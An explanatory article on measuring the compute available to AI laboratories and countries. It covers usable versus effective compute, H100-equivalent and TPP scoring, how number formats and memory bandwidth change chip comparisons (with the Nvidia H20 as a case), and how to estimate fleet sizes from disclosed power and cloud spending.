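# Measuring effective compute constraints in AI research

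## What a chip count leaves out

In artificial intelligence, compute is the calculation used to build and run a model. Most of it happens on accelerators, which are chips designed for AI arithmetic, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Laboratories compete for these chips, governments restrict their export, and people usually compare companies or countries by counting how many each has. A count is a reasonable start, but some of the chips in it are not yet running, some are owned by one company but used by another, and none runs at its rated speed all day. Measuring effective compute constraints means using the count to work out how much calculation a particular laboratory, country or researcher can put to a particular use, and then whether more would help.

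An AI model is stored in hardware as a very large set of numbers called parameters. To run the model, a chip repeatedly multiplies the input by those numbers and adds up the results. To train it, the chip does the same and then adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. One multiplication or addition on numbers with fractions is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. FLOP is an amount of work, and FLOP/s, operations per second, is a speed. *Transformative AI and Compute*, an introductory series on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that people use "compute" for both. It divides computation into logic, memory and interconnect (the links that carry data between parts), and the performance of each depends on the other two. A chip with fast logic and slow memory spends much of its time waiting for data.

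The amount of computation a group of chips can do depends on how long they run, so any comparison needs a period of time. An Nvidia H100, which analysts usually use as the reference for other chips, performs at most about 989 trillion floating-point operations (FLOP) per second on 16-bit numbers. Over thirty days, or 2.6 million seconds, that is at most 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOP per chip, or roughly 10²¹ at 40% of peak speed. In 2023 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimated that the largest training run to date had used around 10²⁵ FLOP. At 40% of peak, ten thousand H100s would need a month for a run of that size, and one thousand would need ten months. Whether the smaller holder can train such a model therefore depends on how long it is willing to wait and who else wants to use the chips in the meantime.

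Training a model for release is only one use of a laboratory's chips. Laboratories also use them for experiments, mostly smaller runs that test which ideas work, and for inference, which means running a trained model to produce answers for customers. OpenAI divided its compute in 2025 roughly evenly between inference and research and development (R&D), according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared what OpenAI and the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax spent on R&D compute with the estimated cost of training the models they released. The final runs accounted for 9.6% of that spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. Their share of actual operations is probably somewhat higher, because experiments tend to use chips less fully than final runs do, with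 time lost to failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs.

Executives openly say that research competes with other uses for chips. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, complained that demand for products such as image generation was making it hard to invest in research. Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, said in a podcast interview, transcribed in Sozai's *Inside Anthropic’s $100 Billion Al Compute Commitment*, that the company uses the same chips for model development, its own staff's work and customers, and moves them between these uses at short notice. He said it keeps a minimum for model development even when that makes customers harder to serve, and that the compute its employees use internally could bring in billions of dollars of revenue if customers had it instead. Managers therefore decide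 what share of a laboratory's chips goes to research, and that share can change within weeks without any change in the chip count.

### Owners and users

Most leading AI developers do not own the chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs from cloud companies. Google DeepMind, by contrast, is part of a company that owns far more chips than DeepMind gets to use. According to Epoch AI, Google's chips also serve the rest of its business, such as search features and recommendation systems, and outside cloud customers. Crediting DeepMind with all of Google's chips would greatly overstate its compute, and counting only the chips OpenAI owns would be an even larger error.

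A lab that rents chips may also lose access to them while they still work. SpaceX owns the Colossus data centres, where it trains its Grok models. According to its share prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), it rents part of this capacity to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, and either side may end the arrangement on 90 days' notice. SpaceX owns the rented chips and Anthropic uses them, but a careful forecaster would treat only the next three months of Anthropic's use as firm. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) summarises a warning to investors in Anthropic's own prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are competitors as well as suppliers and could put their own computing needs first.

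Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to OpenAI's or Anthropic's models through their own services, and the chips that run those models are harder to classify. They earn money for the developer, but the developer may be unable to move them to research. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) counts these chips for Anthropic, which pays for them, but not for OpenAI, which did not pay for them. It estimates that this choice changes a developer's total by 10–25%. For questions about research, it is better to leave these chips out.

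### Two meanings of "effective compute"

The phrase "effective compute" has two established senses, which adjust the raw hardware figure in opposite directions. Engineers use it for what hardware delivers after losses, which can never exceed what the hardware could do at full speed. Qi He (2025) uses this sense in *A Unified Metric Architecture for AI Infrastructure* when discussing the cost of delivering a unit of effective computation, which rises when chips stand idle.

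Forecasters use "effective compute" to mean physical compute multiplied by a factor for better algorithms. An early source, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), compares the operations needed to train a model of interest in 2018 with those needed if researchers had only scaled up the models of 2012 until they were equally capable. Counting hardware, spending and algorithms together, the paper estimates that the effective compute available to the largest experiments grew by a factor of 7.5 million between 2012 and 2018. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) defines the algorithmic factor exactly. If an old method reaches some level of performance with compute C, and a new method reaches the same level with C/f(C), then f(C) is the compute-equivalent gain. If the gain is 10, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP with the new method matches a run of 10²⁵ FLOP with the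 old one. The gain is written as a function of C because it can depend on the size of the run, so a factor measured on small models may not hold for large ones.

A laboratory that uses its chips badly but has excellent algorithms could score low in the first sense and high in the second, so the two senses need separate names. *Usable compute* is the amount of calculation that a given user can actually apply to a given purpose over a given time. *Effective compute* can keep its forecasting sense, in which an algorithmic factor is applied to the count of usable operations. That factor cannot correct an error in the count.

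### The chain from chips to usable compute

Four quantities lead from the holding to the usable amount:

chips held × share running × share open to this user and purpose × utilisation = usable compute

Some of the chips in a count are not running because they are in transit, waiting for a building or electricity, broken, or without a job to run. Even worldwide, the number running can be much lower than the number sold. Manufacturers had sold accelerators equal to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). About 16 million of these were running at that date if chips take three months to go from sale to operation, and about 12 million if they take six.

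The next deduction is for chips that the user cannot use for the task, either because customers are using them or because they are unsuitable. *DICOMPUTE* (2026), a framework for inference on scattered machines, has a strict version of this idea called "eligible utilization". An idle chip does not count toward work that must stay in another country, and a chip with too little memory for a model does not count, whatever its advertised speed.

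Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that a job achieves while it runs. Uptime Institute's *GPU utilization is a confusing metric* (2025) reports that servers used for training operate about 80% of the time, and that even well-optimised models then reach only 35–45% of the chips' peak. Even with such models, the servers therefore average about 28–36% of peak speed over all hours, including downtime.

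Take two invented laboratories, and ask which has more compute for research.

| | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Chips held (same model) | 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Share running | 70%, leaving 70,000 | 90%, leaving 54,000 |
| Share open to research | 50%, leaving 35,000 | 80%, leaving 43,200 |
| Utilisation | 40%, leaving 14,000 | 45%, leaving 19,440 |

Although Lab A has two-thirds more chips, Lab B has 39% more usable compute. The last row gives usable compute as the number of chips that would supply it if they ran constantly at peak speed, which is 14,000 for Lab A's research. If the chips are H100s, that is about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP a month, compared with 5.0 × 10²⁵ for Lab B.

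The order changes at the third row. Lab A is still ahead when only running chips count, but Lab B passes it because it gives a larger share of them to research. The ranking therefore depends on how each company divides its chips, which is among the things outsiders know least about. If Lab A gave 70% of its running chips to research, it would have 19,600 research chips and a very narrow lead. An error in any factor changes the result by the same proportion, so a precise chip count helps little when the allocation is a guess.

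Each share in the chain must be a share of what the previous step left. The University of Chicago's *Utilization* page reports that 94.6% of the GPU-hours installed in the university's cluster were available in the year to date. Jobs took up 77.7% of the available hours, or 73.5% of the installed hours. The page labels both job figures "utilization", so an analyst could easily multiply 94.6% by 73.5% and subtract the downtime twice. Neither figure measures utilisation in the sense used in the chain, because the scheduling software records whether a job has a chip, not whether the chip is busy.

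### Matching the measure to the question

"Who has the most compute?" has no answer until somebody says what the compute is for.

The largest model a laboratory can train depends on how many of its chips can work on one job, how well their links and memory perform at that scale, and how many months the laboratory can spare them. Suppose that a training run has to stay on one site, and that Lab A's 35,000 research chips are all on one site while Lab B's 43,200 are spread evenly over four. Lab A can then put 14,000 chips' worth of speed into a single model, compared with 4,860 for Lab B.

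The total flow of R&D compute is the better guide to which lab can run the most experiments, because many experiments fit on a fraction of a site and scattered chips are much less of a handicap. Lab B again comes out ahead on this measure. The size of a company's biggest model can be misleading here. OpenAI used less compute for the final training run of GPT-5 than for that of the earlier GPT-4.5. But Epoch AI thinks it likely that developing GPT-5 took more compute in total, including experiments, because OpenAI's projected R&D compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

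After research takes its share, Lab A has 35,000 running chips left to serve users and Lab B has 10,800. Answers per second from a given model would measure this capacity better than peak arithmetic, because memory speed often limits inference. The total for serving users should also include the chips that cloud companies use to sell a developer's models, although a count of research compute should leave them out.

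### Other limits, and the binding one

A laboratory can run short of money as well as compute. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP on H100s at 40% of peak takes about 7 million chip-hours. At the $1.50 to $3.00 an hour that Denain and Wu assume, it costs between $10 million and $21 million, not including the experiments behind it. Forlini reports that Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026, against revenue of $11.6 billion. Rao said in the podcast that a company goes out of business if it buys too much compute and falls behind if it buys too little.

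Power supply also limits how much computing a set of chips can do. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) considers a site with a fixed power supply, where adding chips leaves less power for each one, slowing both its arithmetic and its memory. Adding chips can still increase the site's total computing until the slowdown per chip outweighs the gain from having more chips, after which the total falls.

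Data can run short as well. In the scaling law that Epoch AI used for its 2023 forecasts, a model's error is L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data and the other letters are constants. If a laboratory spends new compute on a larger model but uses the same amount of data, only the middle term shrinks, and the error cannot fall below E + B/D^β. Research also needs staff to think of experiments and interpret the results. How far compute can substitute for them is a disputed empirical question.

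These limits are measured in dollars, megawatts, words of text and numbers of people. Even within one data centre, the units cannot be converted into one another. As He notes, a facility's ratio of total power to computing power cannot be turned into operations per watt. But all the limits affect output, and the binding constraint is the input for which a small percentage increase, say 1%, would raise output most. If Lab B's sites have no spare electricity, 1% more chips will add less than 1% to its research computing and perhaps nothing, while 1% more power would let every existing chip run faster. Power is then the binding constraint on the lab's computing. It is the binding constraint on the lab's research only if the researchers have worthwhile experiments to run with the extra operations.

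## Putting different chips on one scale

Lab A and Lab B held the same model of chip, so their counts were easy to compare, but real laboratories and countries hold a mixture. Nvidia's B200 does more than twice as much arithmetic per second as an H100, while the H20, which Nvidia designed for sale in China under US export rules, does about a seventh as much. To add different chips together, an analyst has to pick a property they share and express each chip's value as a multiple of a reference chip's. Most analysts pick peak arithmetic speed, because manufacturers nearly always publish it, and use the H100 as the reference.

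### H100-equivalents

The usual method, used in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, converts chips to H100-equivalents, or H100e. It divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. If a chip cannot calculate with 8-bit numbers, Epoch AI uses its 16-bit speed instead.

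Dividing one chip's peak speed by another's works only if both peaks rest on the same assumptions. Nvidia lists the H100's 8-bit peak as 3,958 trillion operations per second, but the chip reaches that speed only with "sparse" models, in which two of every four parameters are zero and the chip skips them. For ordinary "dense" models, the peak is 1,979 trillion, so dividing another chip's dense peak by the H100's sparse peak would halve that chip's score. Epoch AI uses dense peaks throughout.

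"H100" also refers to several products, and the reference chip is the SXM version. According to NVIDIA's datasheet, the PCIe version performs 24% fewer 8-bit operations per second and reads from its memory 40% more slowly. Lenovo, which sells B200 servers, lists the B200's dense 8-bit peak as 4,500 trillion operations per second. That is 2.27 times the reference chip's 1,979 trillion, so 10,000 B200s count as about 22,700 H100e.

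### Total processing performance

US export rules use a related measure, total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the numbers

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate computations a chip can do, in trillions per second. In each computation, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third. According to the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the factor of 2 in the TPP formula follows the industry practice of counting each such computation as two operations. Datasheet speeds usually include this doubling already, so analysts multiply the datasheet's dense speed by the bit length. For the H100 at 8 bits, this gives a TPP of 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. At 16 bits the chip runs half as fast, so the TPP is the same (989.5 × 16). The B200's TPP is 36,000 and the H20's is 2,368.

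For these chips, dividing TPP by 15,832 gives the same answer as the H100e method. The two measures differ for a chip with no 8-bit mode. A chip that matches the H100 at 16 bits and supports nothing shorter has the same TPP as the H100 but counts as only half an H100e. TPP is the fairer measure for a user whose work needs 16-bit numbers, and H100e is fairer for one who would have used 8-bit numbers.

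The US government once rated computers for export on a single scale, using a formula called CTP. It replaced CTP because the formula gave cheap mass-market machines the same scores as specialised vector computers that mattered more for national security, according to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006).

### The choice of number format

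Shorter numbers are less precise, but a chip can move and multiply them faster. Halving the length doubles the speed on both the H100 and the B200, so the B200 is 2.27 times as fast as the H100 at both 16 and 8 bits. Only the B200 can also calculate with 4-bit numbers, which it does at 9,000 trillion operations per second. For a user who would run 4-bit numbers on a B200 and 8-bit numbers on an H100, the B200 is 4.5 times as fast.

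Rubin, Nvidia's newer chip, doesn't follow the pattern of doubling. Nvidia lists dense peaks of 4,000 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, 17,500 trillion at 8 bits and 35,000 trillion at 4 bits, so one Rubin is worth 4, 9 or 18 H100s depending on the format. The table gives each chip as a multiple of an H100 SXM. The memory row compares how fast each chip reads from its memory, and the last row compares the links to neighbouring chips. The H20 figures come from trade press reports.

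| | H20 | B200 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic | 0.15 | 2.3 | 4.0 |
| 8-bit arithmetic | 0.15 | 2.3 | 8.8 |
| Fastest dense format of each chip | 0.15 | 4.5 | 17.7 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.2 | 2.3 | 5.7 |
| Links to nearby chips | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.3 |

Even "8-bit" can refer to either whole numbers (INT8) or numbers with fractions (FP8), which chips handle separately. Preliminary specifications from the server maker GIGABYTE list a rack of 72 Rubins at 1,260,000 trillion FP8 operations per second but only 18,000 trillion for INT8. Measured by INT8 performance, a Rubin would count as 0.13 H100e, less than an H20.

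The number format also affects comparisons between countries. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*, from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, estimates that unrestricted exports of Nvidia's H200 would shrink the American lead in compute over China to between 1.2 and 6.7 times, depending on Chinese demand and on how widely developers adopt 4-bit numbers, which the H200 cannot use. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* argues that 8-bit comparisons understate newer chips, since developers already train some models at 4 bits. But a 4-bit operation is a fair substitute for an 8-bit one only if the model remains as good. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) reports that simple rounding to 8 bits sharply degraded models above about 6.7 billion parameters until engineers found ways to treat unusually large values separately.

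### When memory sets the speed

Most of a model's numbers sit in separate memory beside the processor. Engineers use the roofline rule to work out when reading them limits a chip's speed:

attainable speed = the lesser of (peak arithmetic) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

Memory bandwidth is how many bytes the chip can read per second, and operations per byte is how much calculation the job does with each byte it reads. Dividing a chip's peak arithmetic rate by its bandwidth gives the number of operations per byte at which the limit changes from memory to arithmetic. An H100 reads 3.35 terabytes per second, so at 8-bit precision it needs 591 operations per byte to reach its peak. An H20 reads about 4.0 terabytes per second and needs only 74.

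No single ratio between the H100 and the H20 is right for every job, because their relative speed depends on how many operations the job does per byte. At 50 operations per byte, the H100 can run at 168 trillion operations per second, which is 8% of its peak, and the H20 can run at 200 trillion. The two chips are equally fast at about 88 operations per byte. At 1,000, both reach their peaks, and the H100 is nearly seven times as fast.

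Running a language model involves jobs at both extremes. The chip processes all of a prompt's tokens (words or pieces of words) together, using each parameter for every token. It then generates the answer one token at a time and has to read the parameters from memory again for each one. Suppose a model has 70 billion one-byte parameters and each token takes two operations per parameter. Processing a 2,000-token prompt takes 280 trillion operations, or at least 0.14 seconds on an H100 and 0.95 seconds on an H20. Generating an answer for a single user requires reading 70 billion bytes per token, which limits the H100 to 48 tokens a second and the H20 to 57.

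Serving several users at once changes the result, because the chip can read a parameter once and use it for all of them. Each extra user adds two operations per byte, so the H100 overtakes the H20 on this part of the work at about 45 users. But the chip also keeps a record of each conversation, called the key-value cache, and rereads it for every new token. Patel and Singh explain that this part of the work stays limited by memory however many users there are, because users cannot share their caches. For Meta's Llama 3 70B, they calculate a cache of 1.3 gigabytes for a conversation of about 4,000 tokens and 42.9 gigabytes for one of 128,000.

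Memory size also matters. After loading the 70-gigabyte model, an H100 with 80 gigabytes has room for about seven of the shorter conversations, while an H20 with 96 gigabytes has room for about nineteen. The H20 can therefore spread each reading of the parameters over more users, which makes its advantage in writing larger in this example than the bandwidth ratio alone.

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of data, according to the common approximation in *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP*, a guide to compute accounting. The chip processes long stretches of text together, as it does when reading a prompt, so peak arithmetic is a better guide to training than to writing. But training also requires thousands of chips working on one model to exchange their parameter updates at every step, and a chip is idle while it waits for an update.

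The roofline rule's reasoning also applies to these exchanges, with link speed in place of memory bandwidth. According to Nvidia's specifications, a Rubin chip can move 19.2 terabytes per second from its own memory, 3 to other chips in its rack and 0.45 to the network outside the rack. To keep the chip equally busy, a byte from that network has to support about 43 times as much calculation as a byte from memory.

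ChinaTalk applies this to two imaginary countries, each with 2 million H100e. One has about 1.55 million chips, with its best ones close together, and the other has about 7 million mostly weaker chips. ChinaTalk concludes that only the country with fewer chips could train leading models, and that the other could not close the gap by adding more. The weaker fleet would lose more time to communication because it has to divide the same work among more chips. But the article does not measure how much more, and without that measurement, its conclusion is too strong. Some weak chips also have fast links. The H20's run at 900 gigabytes per second, as fast as the H100's, according to specifications that were unverified when Guru3D's *NVIDIA Introduces New Product Line for China Adhering to US Export Regulations* reported them.

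### The H20: 224,000 or 1.8 million?

Chinese customers bought about 1,495,000 H20s before sales stopped in April 2025, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*. The article counts them as about 224,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). This follows from the H20's 8-bit peak of 296 trillion operations per second, which is 15% of an H100's and is given in TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024*. ChinaTalk warns that the unit suits training better than inference, for which an H20 is arguably more powerful than an H100.

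TweakTown gives the H20's memory bandwidth as 4.0 terabytes per second, which is 1.19 times the H100's 3.35. Measured by bandwidth, the same chips are equivalent to about 1.8 million H100s, eight times as many. The H100 figure is Nvidia's own, but the H20 figure is hard to confirm. In *Do we have manual/datasheet for NVIDIA H20?*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a prospective buyer who could not find an official datasheet got only the advice to ask the sales team. An error of a few percent would hardly change the eightfold difference.

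Most real work falls between the two figures, usually nearer the lower one than a simple average would suggest. Suppose an H100 spends half its time reading prompts and half writing answers. An H20 doing the same work takes 6.7 times as long to read and 0.84 times as long to write, so it takes 3.8 times as long overall. For that mix, the Chinese H20s are worth about 400,000 H100s. If reading takes only a tenth of the H100's time, they are worth about 1.05 million. An operator that also has other chips can get more out of its H20s by using them only to write answers and the other chips to read prompts. The 1.8 million figure applies to that arrangement, as long as memory remains the limit.

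ChinaTalk's total for China, 2.8 million H100e, includes the 224,000. Replacing that figure with the bandwidth-based 1.8 million would wrongly mix two units, because the rest of the total is based on arithmetic. A total based on bandwidth would require a new score for every chip.

Prices weakly support the roofline rule. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*, which compares chips by TPP, finds that a dollar spent on H20s bought about 0.32 times as much performance as a dollar spent on H100s. Buyers still spent about $18 billion on H20s. The H20 offers about 2.5 times as much memory bandwidth per dollar as the H100, which would make it a bargain for generating text. But Chinese firms could not legally buy H100s, so they might have bought H20s even at a poor price.

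H100e also gives some quite different chips the same score. Nvidia's H200 scores the same as the H100 because their 8-bit peaks are equal, but it has 43% more memory bandwidth, and SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM* describes it as materially faster per chip when memory is the limit. ChinaTalk counts the H800, a version of the H100 for China with slower links between chips, as one full H100e. That is reasonable for a small job on one chip but too high for a large training run.

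### Alternatives to one number

The simplest fix is to give each chip one ratio for training and another for inference. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an Inference Performance Index, which covers memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic. According to summaries in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run AI agents (programs that work through long tasks in many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year by this index, while capacity in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold. A forecast of agent capacity based only on arithmetic would have missed much of that growth.

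Another approach is to time the chips on real work. MLPerf, a set of industry benchmarks, includes tests that measure how long a system takes to train a given model to a given quality. If 64 H100s need 60 minutes and 64 of another chip need 30, the other chip is worth two H100s for that job. The ratio includes the effects of memory, links and software, which peak specifications leave out. For inference, the research firm SemiAnalysis runs a benchmark called InferenceX, which includes long coding tasks like those agents do. SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* criticises static benchmarks because they quickly go out of date and participants often submit software tuned for the test.

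Measured ratios also need to be reported with their test conditions. Nvidia quotes InferenceX results from April 2026 for an open OpenAI model, in which a million tokens cost about $0.09 on an H100 and $0.02 on a B200. The B200 was therefore about 4.5 times better on cost, though it has only 2.3 times the H100's 8-bit arithmetic and memory bandwidth. But the chips ran different software, and the H100 gave each user 66 tokens a second while the B200 gave 55. The lower speed per user favours the B200, since a chip usually produces more tokens in total when it serves more users at once, each more slowly. Tom's Hardware's *InferenceMAX AI benchmark tests software stacks, efficiency, and TCO* explains this trade-off. A fair comparison would fix the speed per user, the length of the conversations and the model.

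The cautious option is to keep the three hardware ratios separate. For arithmetic, memory and links, an H20 is then (0.15, 1.2, 1.0) and a B200 is (2.3, 2.3, 2.0). A B200 is therefore stronger than an H100 on all three measures, while an H20 is stronger or weaker depending on the job. Adding these ratios across a whole fleet is less safe. A fleet of H100s and H20s may have plenty of arithmetic and bandwidth in total, but an H100 cannot use an H20's bandwidth, so the totals make the fleet look better balanced than any chip in it.

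### The case for finer tracking

Some researchers would replace the common scale with a separate model for each type of chip design. They would record what limits each design, track the engineering and manufacturing advances that might remove the limit, and estimate how much the chip's real output would then grow. One reason is that some chips fit none of the usual ratios. Groq's chips keep data on the processor and have no high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that analysts normally track. A tally of HBM bandwidth would count their bandwidth as zero, although they move data at about 150 terabytes per second, nearly twenty times as fast as a B200. Nvidia already sells racks of these chips to run alongside Rubin. If regulators measure only the usual properties, a powerful system of an unusual design could stay below their thresholds.

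Finer tracking is difficult because data is scarce. Epoch AI lists specifications for more than 180 accelerators, but its study of performance per dollar could combine sales and price data for only 24. The study leaves out Groq, Cerebras and the in-house chips of Microsoft and Meta, which are some of the chips finer tracking is meant to capture. A model of real output would also need the number formats, conversation lengths and numbers of simultaneous users at each site, which operators rarely publish. In years when GPUs and similar chips dominate, separate ratios for training and inference probably give most of the benefit for a small part of the work. Unusual designs are worth modelling separately once enough of them are in use to change a total.

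### Choosing a unit

The roofline implies comparing chips by whatever limits the job, in the number format the job uses, and scoring every chip the same way. For training, that usually means comparing dense arithmetic and separately checking that the links are fast enough. For generating text, it means comparing memory bandwidth or, better, measured tokens per second at a stated speed per user. For someone with access to the chips, Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* sensibly recommends testing the arithmetic, memory and network separately, using the roofline to predict the result, and then running the actual model. An outsider who does not know what a fleet is used for should calculate its total by both arithmetic and bandwidth. If the two totals rank two countries or companies differently, the evidence does not support a ranking.

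When two sources differ by a factor of about two, one has often used a sparse peak or a shorter number format. For example, ChinaTalk gives the B200 about 10,000 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, while Lenovo lists 4,500 trillion dense and 9,000 trillion sparse. Link speeds can differ in the same way. Lenovo lists 900 gigabytes per second for the B200, while ChinaTalk's total for eight chips implies 1,800 each, probably because Lenovo counts traffic in only one direction. If a fleet's capacity jumps when nobody has installed a chip, the analyst may have switched to a number format that the newer chips run faster.

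## Estimating capacity from power and spending

To measure a fleet in H100e, an analyst needs to know how many chips it contains, but most laboratories don't publish that number. Figures for power and spending do become public, through investor presentations, company filings and leaks. The analyst can combine these with the power each chip draws, or the hourly price of a chip, to estimate the number of chips.

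### From gigawatts to chips

OpenAI has disclosed the electrical capacity of the data centres it uses: 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts the last figure to 1.74 million H100e, and estimates a 90% chance that the true value is between 1.25 and 2.19 million.

The answer depends on whether the 1.9 GW is IT power or facility power. IT power is the most electricity that the servers and other computing equipment can draw. Facility power also covers cooling and electrical losses in the building. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of facility power to IT power, and Epoch AI assumes a PUE of between 1.1 and 1.7. If OpenAI meant facility power, only 1,118 to 1,727 of its 1,900 megawatts (MW) would be available for computing.

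Epoch AI thinks it is 90% likely that OpenAI meant IT power. The industry quotes IT power more often, and if OpenAI meant total facility power, it would have just over 1 million H100e, which Epoch AI considers surprisingly low. That low figure is weak evidence because it requires a PUE near 1.7. With a PUE of 1.1, OpenAI would have about 1.6 million H100e even if it meant facility power.

The next step is to find the power per chip. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, but its server also powers other processors, memory and fans. A server with eight H100s draws up to 10,200 watts, or 1,275 per chip. Epoch AI adds 14% for computing equipment outside the server, for a total of about 1,453 watts per chip. At that rate, one megawatt of IT power runs about 688 H100s. Dividing by 700 watts instead would give more than twice as many.

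Nvidia's newer GB200 needs 2,090 watts on the same basis and counts as 2.53 H100e. A megawatt of GB200s therefore supplies:

1,000,000 ÷ 2,090 × 2.53 ≈ 1,211 H100e

OpenAI has not said which chips it rents. Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling, because OpenAI mostly uses Nvidia chips and keeps them for several years under long contracts. For the end of 2025, this gives about 1.48 chips of the H100's generation for every GB200. Together they draw 1.48 × 1,453 + 2,090 ≈ 4,240 watts and supply 1.48 + 2.53 = 4.01 H100e, or about 945 H100e per megawatt. The table adds Epoch AI's figures for Amazon's and Google's chips.

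| | IT power per chip (watts) | H100e per chip | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,453 | 1.00 | 688 |
| GB200 | 2,090 | 2.53 | 1,211 |
| 1.48 H100s to one GB200 | 1,710 | 1.62 | 945 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 871 | 0.66 | 754 |
| Google's TPUs (fleet average) | | | 1,009 |

Multiplying 945 H100e per MW by 1,900 MW gives 1.80 million H100e. The full model's estimate of 1.74 million is slightly lower, probably because it also includes the A100, which is older and less efficient, and the GB300, which draws more power than the GB200.

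Newer chips do more arithmetic per watt, so the conversion rate from power to computing capacity rises every year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023, or 515 per megawatt of disclosed power. The rate was about 640 a year later and 917 at the end of 2025. OpenAI's power roughly tripled each year while its computing capacity roughly quadrupled, so a forecaster who assumed that capacity grows at the same rate as power would underestimate capacity.

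### How wrong the power estimate could be

If all of OpenAI's chips were H100s, 1.9 GW would run 1.3 million H100e, and if all were GB200s, it would run 2.3 million. The real mix depends partly on how long chips take to go from sale to operation, since a longer delay means fewer of the newest chips were running at the end of the year. Epoch AI assumes a delay of between half a quarter and two quarters, which puts the conversion rate between about 17% below and 16% above its central value. The allowance for equipment outside the server matters about as much. Epoch AI puts it between 0%, which would raise the total by 14%, and 35%, which would lower it by 16%.

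OpenAI seems to round its figures to the nearest 0.1 GW, so the true numbers could be up to 50 MW higher or lower. That is 25% of the 2023 figure but less than 3% of the 2025 one.

SpaceX has published both chip counts and power for its Colossus site, which makes the site a useful test. By about April 2026, it had roughly 200,000 H100-generation chips and 250,000 chips from the GB200 and GB300 generations. At the watts per chip above, they would need about 830 MW of IT power. SpaceX reported a capacity of 1.0 GW for 31 March. The extra 20% could be cooling or spare capacity, or the last chips may not yet have been running. An estimate based only on the 1.0 GW figure, treating it as IT power and assuming the correct chip mix, would have been about 1.0 million H100e, compared with about 830,000 from the chip counts.

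The method will also become harder to apply to OpenAI. According to Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), which tracks large chip installations, only 10 of the 26 GW in OpenAI's publicly disclosed deals are for Nvidia systems. The rest are for AMD chips and a custom chip from Broadcom. As these arrive, Nvidia's sales will become less useful for estimating how much computing power OpenAI gets per megawatt.

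### From dollars to chips

A laboratory that rents its chips pays by the hour, directly or through a longer contract, and a year has 8,760 hours. So:

capacity in H100e = yearly spending rate ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760)

Estimating capacity on a given date requires the spending rate on that date. Anthropic reportedly spent $2.5 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025, and by December 2024 it was spending much more per month than its average for that year. If the rate grew steadily by a factor of 2.72 a year, the total for 2025 would be 1.72 times the annual rate at the start of the year, so that starting rate would be $6.8 billion ÷ 1.72, or about $4 billion a year. Epoch AI uses a slightly lower figure, $3.58 billion, because it thinks growth was probably faster late in 2025 than early in the year.

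For the price, Epoch AI uses $1.95 per H100e-hour. One-year H100 rentals cost a little over $2 in 2024, and Anthropic probably paid less because it signed longer contracts and used cheaper chips from Amazon and Google. The result is:

$3.58 billion ÷ ($1.95 × 8,760) ≈ 209,000 H100e

The 90% interval is 145,000 to 298,000. Using the 2024 total of $2.5 billion instead of the year-end rate would have given 146,000, near the bottom of that interval.

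OpenAI's spending can be used to check the power estimate. OpenAI reportedly paid $6.8 billion for cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. From these figures, Epoch AI estimates that it had 1.64 million H100e at the end of 2025, with an interval of 1.14 to 2.41 million. This is within 6% of the estimate from power. The agreement is stronger evidence that the 1.9 GW is IT power than Epoch AI's surprise at the alternative, but the figure could still be facility power with a low PUE. The estimates for the end of 2024 differ more, at 506,000 H100e from spending and 384,000 from power, though their intervals overlap.

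Nvidia's accounts provide a rougher check. In its report for the year ending January 2026, Nvidia wrote that one "AI research and deployment company" contributed a meaningful amount of revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. OpenAI describes itself in those words. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold more than 13 million H100e by the end of 2025, so 1.74 million would be up to 13% of the total, large enough for Nvidia to mention.

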